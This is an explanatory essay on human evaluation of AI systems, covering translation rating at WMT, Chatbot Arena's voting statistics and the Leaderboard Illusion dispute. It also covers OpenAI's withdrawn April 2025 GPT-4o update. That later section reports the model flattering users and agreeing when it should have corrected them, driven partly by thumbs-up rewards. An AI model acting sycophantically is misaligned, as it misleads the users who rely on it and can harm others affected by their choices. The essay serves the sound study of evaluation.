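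Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. With this weight and the limit of five errors, minor errors in one passage can never outweigh a single major one. The exact weight has little effect on the order of the systems, since counting only major errors produced almost the same ranking.

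### How the ranking changed

These are the Chinese-to-English results:

| Translation | WMT 2020 rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not ranked | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| WeChat | 3 | 4.99 | 4.02 | 5.13 |
| Tencent | 4 | 5.04 | 3.99 | 5.19 |
| OPPO | 7 | 5.07 | 3.99 | 5.20 |
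| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 5.07 | 3.97 | 5.41 |
| DiDi | 2 | 4.91 | 3.95 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

WMT had ranked only one human translation, and placed it last of nine. Both groups of professionals put the two human translations first and second. On the shared 0–6 scale, professionals saw a bigger gap between the weaker human translation and the best machine translation (0.26) than between the best and worst machine translations (0.14). The crowd raters saw almost no difference between human and machine translations, and gave their highest score to a machine translation.

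The human translation accounts for much of the disagreement. Among the eight machine systems alone, WMT's ranking and the error points put 18 of the 28 pairs in the same order. WMT's raters had also judged each output against another human translation, which may have counted against a translator who chose different words. The change in WMT's ranking therefore reflects more than expertise, but this problem does not affect the 0–6 scores.

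In English-to-German, WMT had ranked the three human translations first, fourth and tenth of ten, while the professionals ranked them first, second and third. The translation WMT ranked tenth was a deliberately free paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues believe crowd raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. That cannot be the whole explanation, since WMT's raters for this language pair were researchers and translators, and the study's own crowd raters ranked the paraphrase fifth.

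Freitag and colleagues treat the MQM scores as the standard for judging other methods, so crowd raters who disagreed with those scores were wrong by definition. The best support for that choice is that the second group of professionals, using a much simpler method, ranked the systems in mostly the same order. The two professional groups agreed less about single passages, where the correlation between the 0–6 scores and the error points was only about 0.5. A reliable ranking therefore takes many ratings of each system. The study's estimate is 951 for English-to-German and 3,720 for Chinese-to-English.

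### Choosing and training raters

The professionals also differed in severity. In Chinese-to-English, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 error points per passage and the harshest 6.27, even though each rated equal numbers of passages from every system. Rater calibration means training raters, or adjusting their scores, so that a given score means the same thing whoever gives it.

Rater calibration usually starts with selection. The MQM guidelines suggest testing candidates on a calibration set that contains known errors. An evaluator might put ten mistakes into clean translations and hire only people who find at least eight without marking much correct text as wrong. This tests whether raters can spot errors, but a rater can pass and still judge those errors unusually harshly.

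Anchors, which are descriptions or examples of what each score means, address severity more directly. WMT's earlier guidelines described a score of 66 as good, with "small issues". *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) revises them to define 65–80 as needing light proofreading and 45–60 as usable only after substantial revision. It also restricts scores to steps of five and adds an interactive tutorial with errors of known severity. In a small trial with professional English-to-Japanese translators, the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, while the time per passage rose from 151 seconds to 167. The trial changed the anchors, scale and tutorial together, so it can't show which of them helped.

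*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) gives good reason to doubt that a few minutes of instruction can turn crowd raters into experts. The study asked non-experts whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. Without training, they did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's texts from human ones. Detailed instructions, annotated examples and side-by-side pairs raised accuracy to 55% at most, and the gain was not consistent across the three kinds of text. However, GPT-3 is long obsolete, and identifying an author is a different task from judging quality.

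Once rating starts, evaluators can slip in repeated control items to check whether a rater gives the same output the same score twice. In a larger trial by Zouhar and colleagues, where raters saw one translation at a time, a rater's two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7 points on average, compared with 20.0 points between two different raters. Evaluators can use repeated items to detect careless raters but not harsh ones, who may be perfectly consistent.

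Identifying harsh raters requires a calibration set that everyone rates. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how WMT introduced one that year, after deciding that its earlier quality checks cost too much and were unreliable. Every annotator for a language pair completed the same control task. The correlation between annotators on this task was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Much of the difference probably comes from the spread in translation quality, since the Arabic entries' average scores ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, while every Maasai entry scored below 10.

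### Standardising scores

Suppose two raters score the same three translations:

| | First | Second | Third | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Lenient rater | 80 | 85 | 90 | 85 | 5 |

They agree completely about the order, yet the harsh rater's favourite has a lower score than the lenient rater's least favourite. If the harsh rater had judged only one system's outputs and the lenient rater only another's, the first system would have looked much worse for no good reason. Standardising replaces each score with a z-score:

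z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

For the harsh rater, this gives (30 − 50) / 20 = −1 for the first translation, and 0 and 1 for the other two. The lenient rater's scores also become −1, 0 and 1, so the difference between the two raters disappears.

Standardising scores removes differences in how raters use the scale, but it cannot correct for errors they missed, as WMT's 2020 Chinese-to-English results show. On raw scores, DeepMind's system came first and VolcTrans fifth. After standardising, VolcTrans came first and DeepMind sixth, the same places they held among the machine systems on the professionals' error points. But DiDi's system moved up from third to second, although the professionals put it second to last, and the human translation stayed at the bottom.

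Differences in severity are only part of what separates raters. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, ten professional annotators with degrees in English scored 651 translations from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. A rater who was harsher than the others by a constant amount would still prefer the same translation in each pair, but the annotators' preferences matched a standard set by translation experts in only 54.7% of pairs, even though the experts had built it by revising the annotators' own scores. The report contrasts the 15.6 points with 3.3 for its automated grader, which is unfair to the annotators because it compares ten different people with ten runs of the same grader.

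### The many-facet Rasch model

Standardising assumes that every rater received an equally good set of outputs. If one rater happened to get only excellent translations, the formula would still pull their average down to 0. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s for examinations with several examiners, avoids this by estimating the quality of each output, the difficulty of each criterion and the severity of each rater together:

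log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = Q − D − S − T_k

Here P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. Q is the quality of the output, D is how hard it is to do well on the criterion, S is the rater's severity, and T_k is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. All four are on the same scale, so they can be added and subtracted.

The simplest case is a pass-or-fail rating, which has only one step, so T can be set to 0. Suppose an output has a quality of 2 and accuracy has a difficulty of 0.5. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds of a pass are 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, a probability of 62%. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the log-odds are 2.5, a probability of 92%. The lenient rater would also have a 62% chance of passing a much worse output, with a quality of 0. In the model, a pass from the harsh rater is therefore better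 evidence of quality.

A program searches for the values that best fit all the ratings. This works only if the raters overlap in what they rate. If one person rates only the first system and another only the second, the data cannot distinguish a harsh rater from a weak system. A shared control task provides the overlap.

The basic model also assumes that each rater is equally severe on every criterion, which is often unrealistic. One of Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English professionals gave almost twice the average number of points for fluency errors, but slightly fewer than average for accuracy errors. An evaluator can add a term for such habits if there are enough ratings to estimate it. Neither the model nor a plain average can correct a mistake that all the raters share. WMT's organisers said that their control task would let them model annotators' bias, but the official 2025 ranking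 uses plain averages. Each annotator scored outputs from several systems, which limits how much a harsh annotator can lower any single system's score relative to the others.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT has since stopped using crowd raters who see only a reference translation. In 2025 it used MQM for two language pairs and a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for the other 14. In ESA, annotators mark major and minor errors without classifying them, then score the passage themselves on the old 0 to 100 scale.

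WMT (2026) announced a move for 2026 to Zouhar and colleagues' contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on one of that year's automated graders, confirms that WMT had not used the method before. Annotators read the source only once for several translations, and noticing an error in one can help them spot the same error in another. In Zouhar and colleagues' larger trial, showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the time per translated passage from 77.8 seconds to 53.7 and the average difference between raters from 20.0 points to 17.0. It did not make raters more consistent with themselves. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by about half a point on average, too little to matter in most comparisons.

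General-purpose language models now do very well in these evaluations. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. Human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues caution that WMT's human translations contain some errors, and that annotators' stylistic preferences may have affected the results.

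The choice of annotators may also matter. In six of the 15 pairs, the annotators were professional translators or experienced linguists, and the human translation reached the top group in five. In the other nine, the annotators were high-performing bilingual speakers from a crowd platform or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students, and the human translation reached the top group in one. This fits the findings of Freitag and colleagues, but the two sets of pairs also involve different languages, and models are weaker in some of them, such as Icelandic. Such a pattern is also fragile. In English-to-Japanese, the human translation came first at WMT, but Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate part of the same material and got different results. The human translation came fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or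 four.

Annotators also miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that highly skilled translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, while those annotators had found only 21% of the skilled translators' errors. A separate set of ESA annotations found 52%, so much of the problem seems to lie in how people applied the method. The skilled translators missed 35% of the errors in that set, which suggests that experts also disagree about what counts as an error. Automated graders were much worse than people at locating errors in 2025. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best scored 9–13% on a measure of overlap with human markings, compared with 47% for people.

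Error marking also gives no credit for excellence. Kocmi and colleagues report that a researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 English-to-Serbian documents from the 2025 evaluation. The official annotators had missed some words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked some correct passages as wrong. The researcher also marked "rewards", passages that departed from the original wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans had the highest share, 5.7%, although it made many errors and had finished in the middle of the official ranking. Gemini still beat the human translation on errors and overall score, so in this case the more careful reading confirmed its lead.

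Early results from 2026 also suggest that frontier models are strong at translation. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built an entry by choosing among translations from seven models. The entry matched the strongest systems in the human evaluation where it kept a frontier model's version, and scored up to 17 points lower where it did not. The team built it because ten of the 2026 language pairs had no human translation, and for others WMT encouraged translators to start from machine output. This saves money but leaves fewer independent human translations to compare with machine output.

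## Chatbot Arena: public votes when the best models are close

Chatbot Arena lets the public write the requests and judge the answers, whereas WMT's organisers choose the texts and recruit the annotators. Anyone can visit the free website, type a request and read answers from two anonymous models side by side. Visitors can vote for either answer, call a tie or declare both bad, and they learn the models' names only after voting. The research organisation LMSYS opened the site in April 2023. It later took the name LMArena and, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), became Arena on 28 January 2026.

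In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose pairwise comparison because it is hard to hold so many strangers to one grading standard. Users write their own prompts, which keeps the questions fresh, and the researchers filter out conversations that mention a model or company by name. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, reports a total of more than 5.5 million text votes. These voters are not a random sample of AI users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models.

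### From votes to ratings

A model's plain win rate depends on its opponents, so a mediocre model can do well by meeting weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for this by giving each AI model a strength, ξ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases, so the predicted odds for A against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a win rate of 69%, even if no one has compared the two directly. This works only if one number can describe each model's strength. If C beat A, no set of strengths would fit all three results.

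The Arena publishes strengths on the scale used for Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

A gap of 10 points therefore means a win rate of only 51.4%. To tell a win rate of p from a coin toss, an evaluator needs roughly this many votes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes:

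| Gap in points | Win rate of the stronger model | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |

These figures are for direct votes between two models, without ties. Arena ratings also draw on the models' matches against others, but close ratings remain uncertain. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1505 ± 8 points from 7,252 votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese outlet IT之家. By early September, IT之家 reported, it had 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. Because these ranges overlap, the ratings did not establish which model was better, even after almost 100,000 votes in total.

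### Length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or more neatly formatted, whatever it says. Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced, estimates this effect and removes it from the ratings by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds that A wins = (ξ_A − ξ_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, z is based on this ratio:

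(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) have a ratio of about 0.02, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33. The other terms count headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS normalised all four so that their weights are comparable.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer gains about 43 rating points and would win 56% of the votes against an equally strong model. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers also contain more lists.

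After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are long obsolete, but the changes were much larger than the differences between today's leaders.

Style control can also remove too much. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and often better, so subtracting the effect of length may also subtract some credit for quality. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the method to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also uses style control.

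### The dispute over private testing

The most detailed criticism of the site comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under aliases, see how each scored, and publish only the best result. Of the variants entered from January to March 2025, they traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

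Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 27 variants were identical and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on the site by secretly entering two identical copies of one model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise.

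The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. This estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so luck alone would put the highest-rated of 50 identical variants about 14 points too high.

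New votes remove luck, but not the advantage a developer gains by tuning a model to voters' tastes. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference, and the site said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that would rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. Companies can also train directly on users' approval, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

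Singh and colleagues argue that unequal access to the site's data makes such tuning easier for large companies. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they experimentally raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning material from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena replies that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would have reacted. The objection is fair, but the small gains elsewhere suggest that the model had mostly learned to suit one kind of test.

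Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The critics wanted the site to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena said that all developers could already test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it publishes results only for publicly available models. But it agreed that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model collected another 2,000 votes.

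### Expert prompts and occupations

The site has also tried to separate hard questions from easy ones. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (May 2024) announced a ranking based on the roughly 20% of prompts that met at least six criteria, such as specificity and domain knowledge. In November 2025 the site added Arena Expert, which is limited to the hardest prompts from expert users.

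Some models that looked equal on general prompts were far apart on these. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* gives ratings from 1 December 2025, with style control applied:

| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Grok led by 5 points on general prompts, so it would win 50.7% of the votes. Claude led by 105 points on expert prompts and would win about 65%. By the formula above, an evaluator would need 38,000 votes to detect the first gap but only about 90 to detect the second. Among 139 models, those that reason at length before answering had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9.

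Arena attributes the larger gaps to experts' higher standards. But both the questions and the voters change between the two columns, so the larger gaps could also come from harder questions that expose weaknesses anyone could see. Isolating the effect of expertise would require experts and other users to judge the same answers.

Data from Scale AI's rival ranking has the same limitation. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed over 100,000 comparisons and found that users' professions strongly shape which models they prefer. But professionals also ask different questions. Scale Labs rated 50.7% of lawyers' prompts about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine as highly difficult.

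By 2026 specialised rankings were common. Arena lets readers filter its rankings by expert prompts or by occupation, and other researchers have built separate sites. *DSArena* (2026) introduces one for complete data-science reports and describes earlier ones for computer code and scientific questions. The order of the models depends on the task. In mid-November 2026 Google led Arena's general ranking, while IT之家 described Anthropic as keeping its position in the rankings for agents and website design.

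### Are the best models converging?

Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied in November 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The top models are also close in Arena's public votes, but their order is different. For 16–22 November, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503, a gap that corresponds to a 53.4% win rate for Carbon against Fable. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth.

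But the gap between first and tenth place widened from at most 15 points in early September to 26 in late November. The best Chinese models were about 40 points behind the leader, which still gives them 44% of the votes against it.

Gaps between developers can be much larger on benchmarks than in the Arena. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, yet Arena's voters put Muse Wonder 8 points ahead of Fable 5.2. The Arena measures what its users prefer on their own requests, so both results can be right. Together they support only a narrow version of the claim that capabilities are converging, namely that a few models are close at the top and many more are close on the kinds of requests people bring to a public website.

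The choice of requests has a large effect on how far apart two models appear. Chiang and colleagues compared two early models, GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70b, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. Another model graded the answers. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on recommending and rating films. If nearly everyone had asked about films, the two models would have looked almost equal.

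### Why close models need expert raters

To check whether voters missed things, Chiang and colleagues also asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge a sample of battles blind. The students used a search engine to check facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the public's votes 73–83% of the time, and with each other 79–90% of the time. Most of the difference came from voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo an 81.2% win rate against Llama-2-13b, while the two students whose results the paper reports gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. Voters picked the right winner but underestimated its lead, which matters little when the lead is large.

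The same weakness can reverse the result when models are close. Suppose model A makes a serious mistake in 6% of its answers and model B in 2%, and they are otherwise equally good. Experts who notice every mistake choose the correct answer when only one has a mistake and split evenly the rest of the time, so B wins 52% of their votes. Now suppose public voters notice only one mistake in ten, and A's attractive formatting wins it an extra 1.5% of the votes. B's win rate falls to 48.7%, so A looks better.

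As with the medicine leaflet, adding more raters who miss the same mistakes would not help. The expected squared error of a measured win rate is approximately

bias² + 0.25 / n

where n is the number of votes. The bias in this example is 3.3 percentage points, the difference between 52% and 48.7%. Random error is equally large at about 230 votes and falls to 0.05 points at a million, while the bias stays at 3.3. If the experts had instead preferred B 70% of the time, the same bias would have left B comfortably ahead. As models get closer, evaluators therefore need raters with less bias as well as more ratings.

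Gostev's data suggest that obvious failures have become rarer. Among the top 25 models, voters called both answers bad in 17–20% of battles before reasoning models appeared, and in about 9% in the latest period the talk covered. On expert software prompts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less in medicine, finance and law, perhaps because developers had focused less on those fields. However, these rates reflect only the faults that voters noticed.

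Experience with AI may not be enough to make voters notice hidden faults. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For 14 frequently compared pairs of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and individual voters also became harsher over time. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share did not change in 2024. If voters had been learning to spot hidden faults, that share would probably have risen, since weaker models should have more of them. The evidence is indirect, because stricter voters also picked a winner less often.

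If evaluators collected expert votes in the same way as public ones, detecting a 52% win rate would take about 4,900 votes, or at least 245 hours at three minutes each. Experts would spend most of that time on pairs in which neither answer contains a mistake. If they instead recorded which answers had serious mistakes, as WMT's professionals do, about 400 comparisons would be enough. In roughly 30 of those, only one answer would have a mistake, and about three-quarters of the time it would be A's. This assumes that the experts find every mistake, which even WMT's skilled translators did not.

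## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings against expert testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on the basis of ratings from its users, although some of its expert testers had doubts. The update proved sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

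### OpenAI's account

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail.

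OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

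Before the release, the offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and usage. The doubts came from experienced model designers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the doubts because users had liked the model, and later said this was the wrong call.

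### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. The team's concerns are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, unless the company was counting only what testers formally reported.

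Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version that OpenAI restored. If that version was already sycophantic, a reward signal added in April cannot be the whole cause of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

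### Why a rating in the moment rewards agreement

Suppose someone plans to spend their savings on opening a café and asks a chatbot for its opinion. Answer A praises the idea, while answer B points out that the rent would take half of the expected sales. Answer A is more pleasant to read, so it may well get the thumbs-up, and the owner will not go back to change that rating if the café fails a year later.

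Whether training then favours A depends on how much weight the thumbs data get. Suppose the main reward signal gives A 0.4 and B 0.7, and the thumbs signal gives A 0.9 and B 0.6. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, B scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.55. At 60%, A scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.64, and the model learns to flatter even though each signal's scores are unchanged. OpenAI describes this kind of shift, but has not published the weights it gave the signals.

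Sycophancy may also harm people other than the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a more candid model. Participants rated the sycophantic model higher on quality and trust and were more willing to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. Its answers also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and that person has no way to rate them.

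Thumbs ratings have problems besides flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on making chatbots more engaging, describes models trained to predict which answers would get a thumbs-up. Users often skipped the rating after a clarifying question and clicked only once they had a concrete answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to reward those too. The developers stopped optimising directly for its predictions and now use them only as an additional score when ranking candidate answers.

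Still, people don't reward agreement everywhere. In Meta's study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to measure how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human preferences. In the Chatbot Arena data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with no difference in agreeableness in the rest. In Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and agreeing was therefore reasonable. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in the Arena data, while the Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

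These results are evidence that people don't always prefer flattery. They are less reassuring about thumbs ratings, because an Arena voter can compare a flattering answer with a frank one, while a ChatGPT user normally sees only one answer. Repeated training updates in the same direction can also turn a weak preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

### Confident answers and missed errors

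An older experiment shows that tone can affect even judgements of fact. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) first had crowd raters mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, while a separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A factual error lowered the quality score by about 0.35 points, roughly half as much as a formatting error did.

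The researchers then had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about style, such as to sound authoritative or to sound unsure. This produced 1,500 outputs. One group of crowd raters marked the errors, another scored overall quality, and a third judged how assertive and complex the language was. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error:

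| Style of the answers | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Of the first three groups, the crowd raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least. The researchers found the reverse. The crowd reported factual errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at 9% of it in assertive ones. The raters had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so they either skipped this step or did it less carefully when an answer sounded confident. Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors they reported.

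Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks were not strictly unbiased. If they spread the 300 outputs evenly over the five styles, each style had at most 60, and the differences between the researchers' own rates could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance. The models date from 2023 and made far more factual errors than current ones, but the finding is about the people who rated their outputs.

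Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't establish which caused which, since better answers may justify more confidence. But a company that trained a model on such scores would reward a confident tone along with whatever real quality the scores captured.

### Rating the expectation

Users also bring expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before starting, each person saw a page introducing the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

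Everyone then rated their model before and after using it for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to a possible employer and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, people who expected a stronger model than they had rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among people who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after they used the model, but it didn't close. GPT-5 graded the finished work against a rubric. The quality of the work depended on which model people actually used, and the model's description had no reliable effect.

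The researchers also looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. In this table, 0.47 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor had a rating change 0.47 standard deviations higher:

| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

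Neither of the two quality figures is distinguishable from zero, but the measurements were very noisy, and noise pulls such figures towards zero. GPT-5's grades had an average correlation of 0.30 with the mean of three human raters. The raters' correlation with one another was also 0.30, which Morabito and colleagues present as evidence that the grader did about as well as a person. That comparison favours GPT-5, because a mean of three raters is less noisy than a single rater and so easier to correlate with. Even so, the grades were good enough to detect the difference between strong and weak models, and the changes in users' ratings did not follow that difference.

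Users' expectations probably do not explain why HH won its A/B test. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so both groups presumably expected much the same thing. The result for confidence seems more relevant. People thought better of a model when it made them feel capable, whether or not their work was good, and a model can do that by flattering them.

### What a vague impression is worth

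The testers' sense that the model was "slightly off" was weak evidence that the update was bad, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI should simply have trusted them. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers flag 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so 77% of their warnings would be false alarms. A company that cancelled every flagged update would lose a lot of good work.

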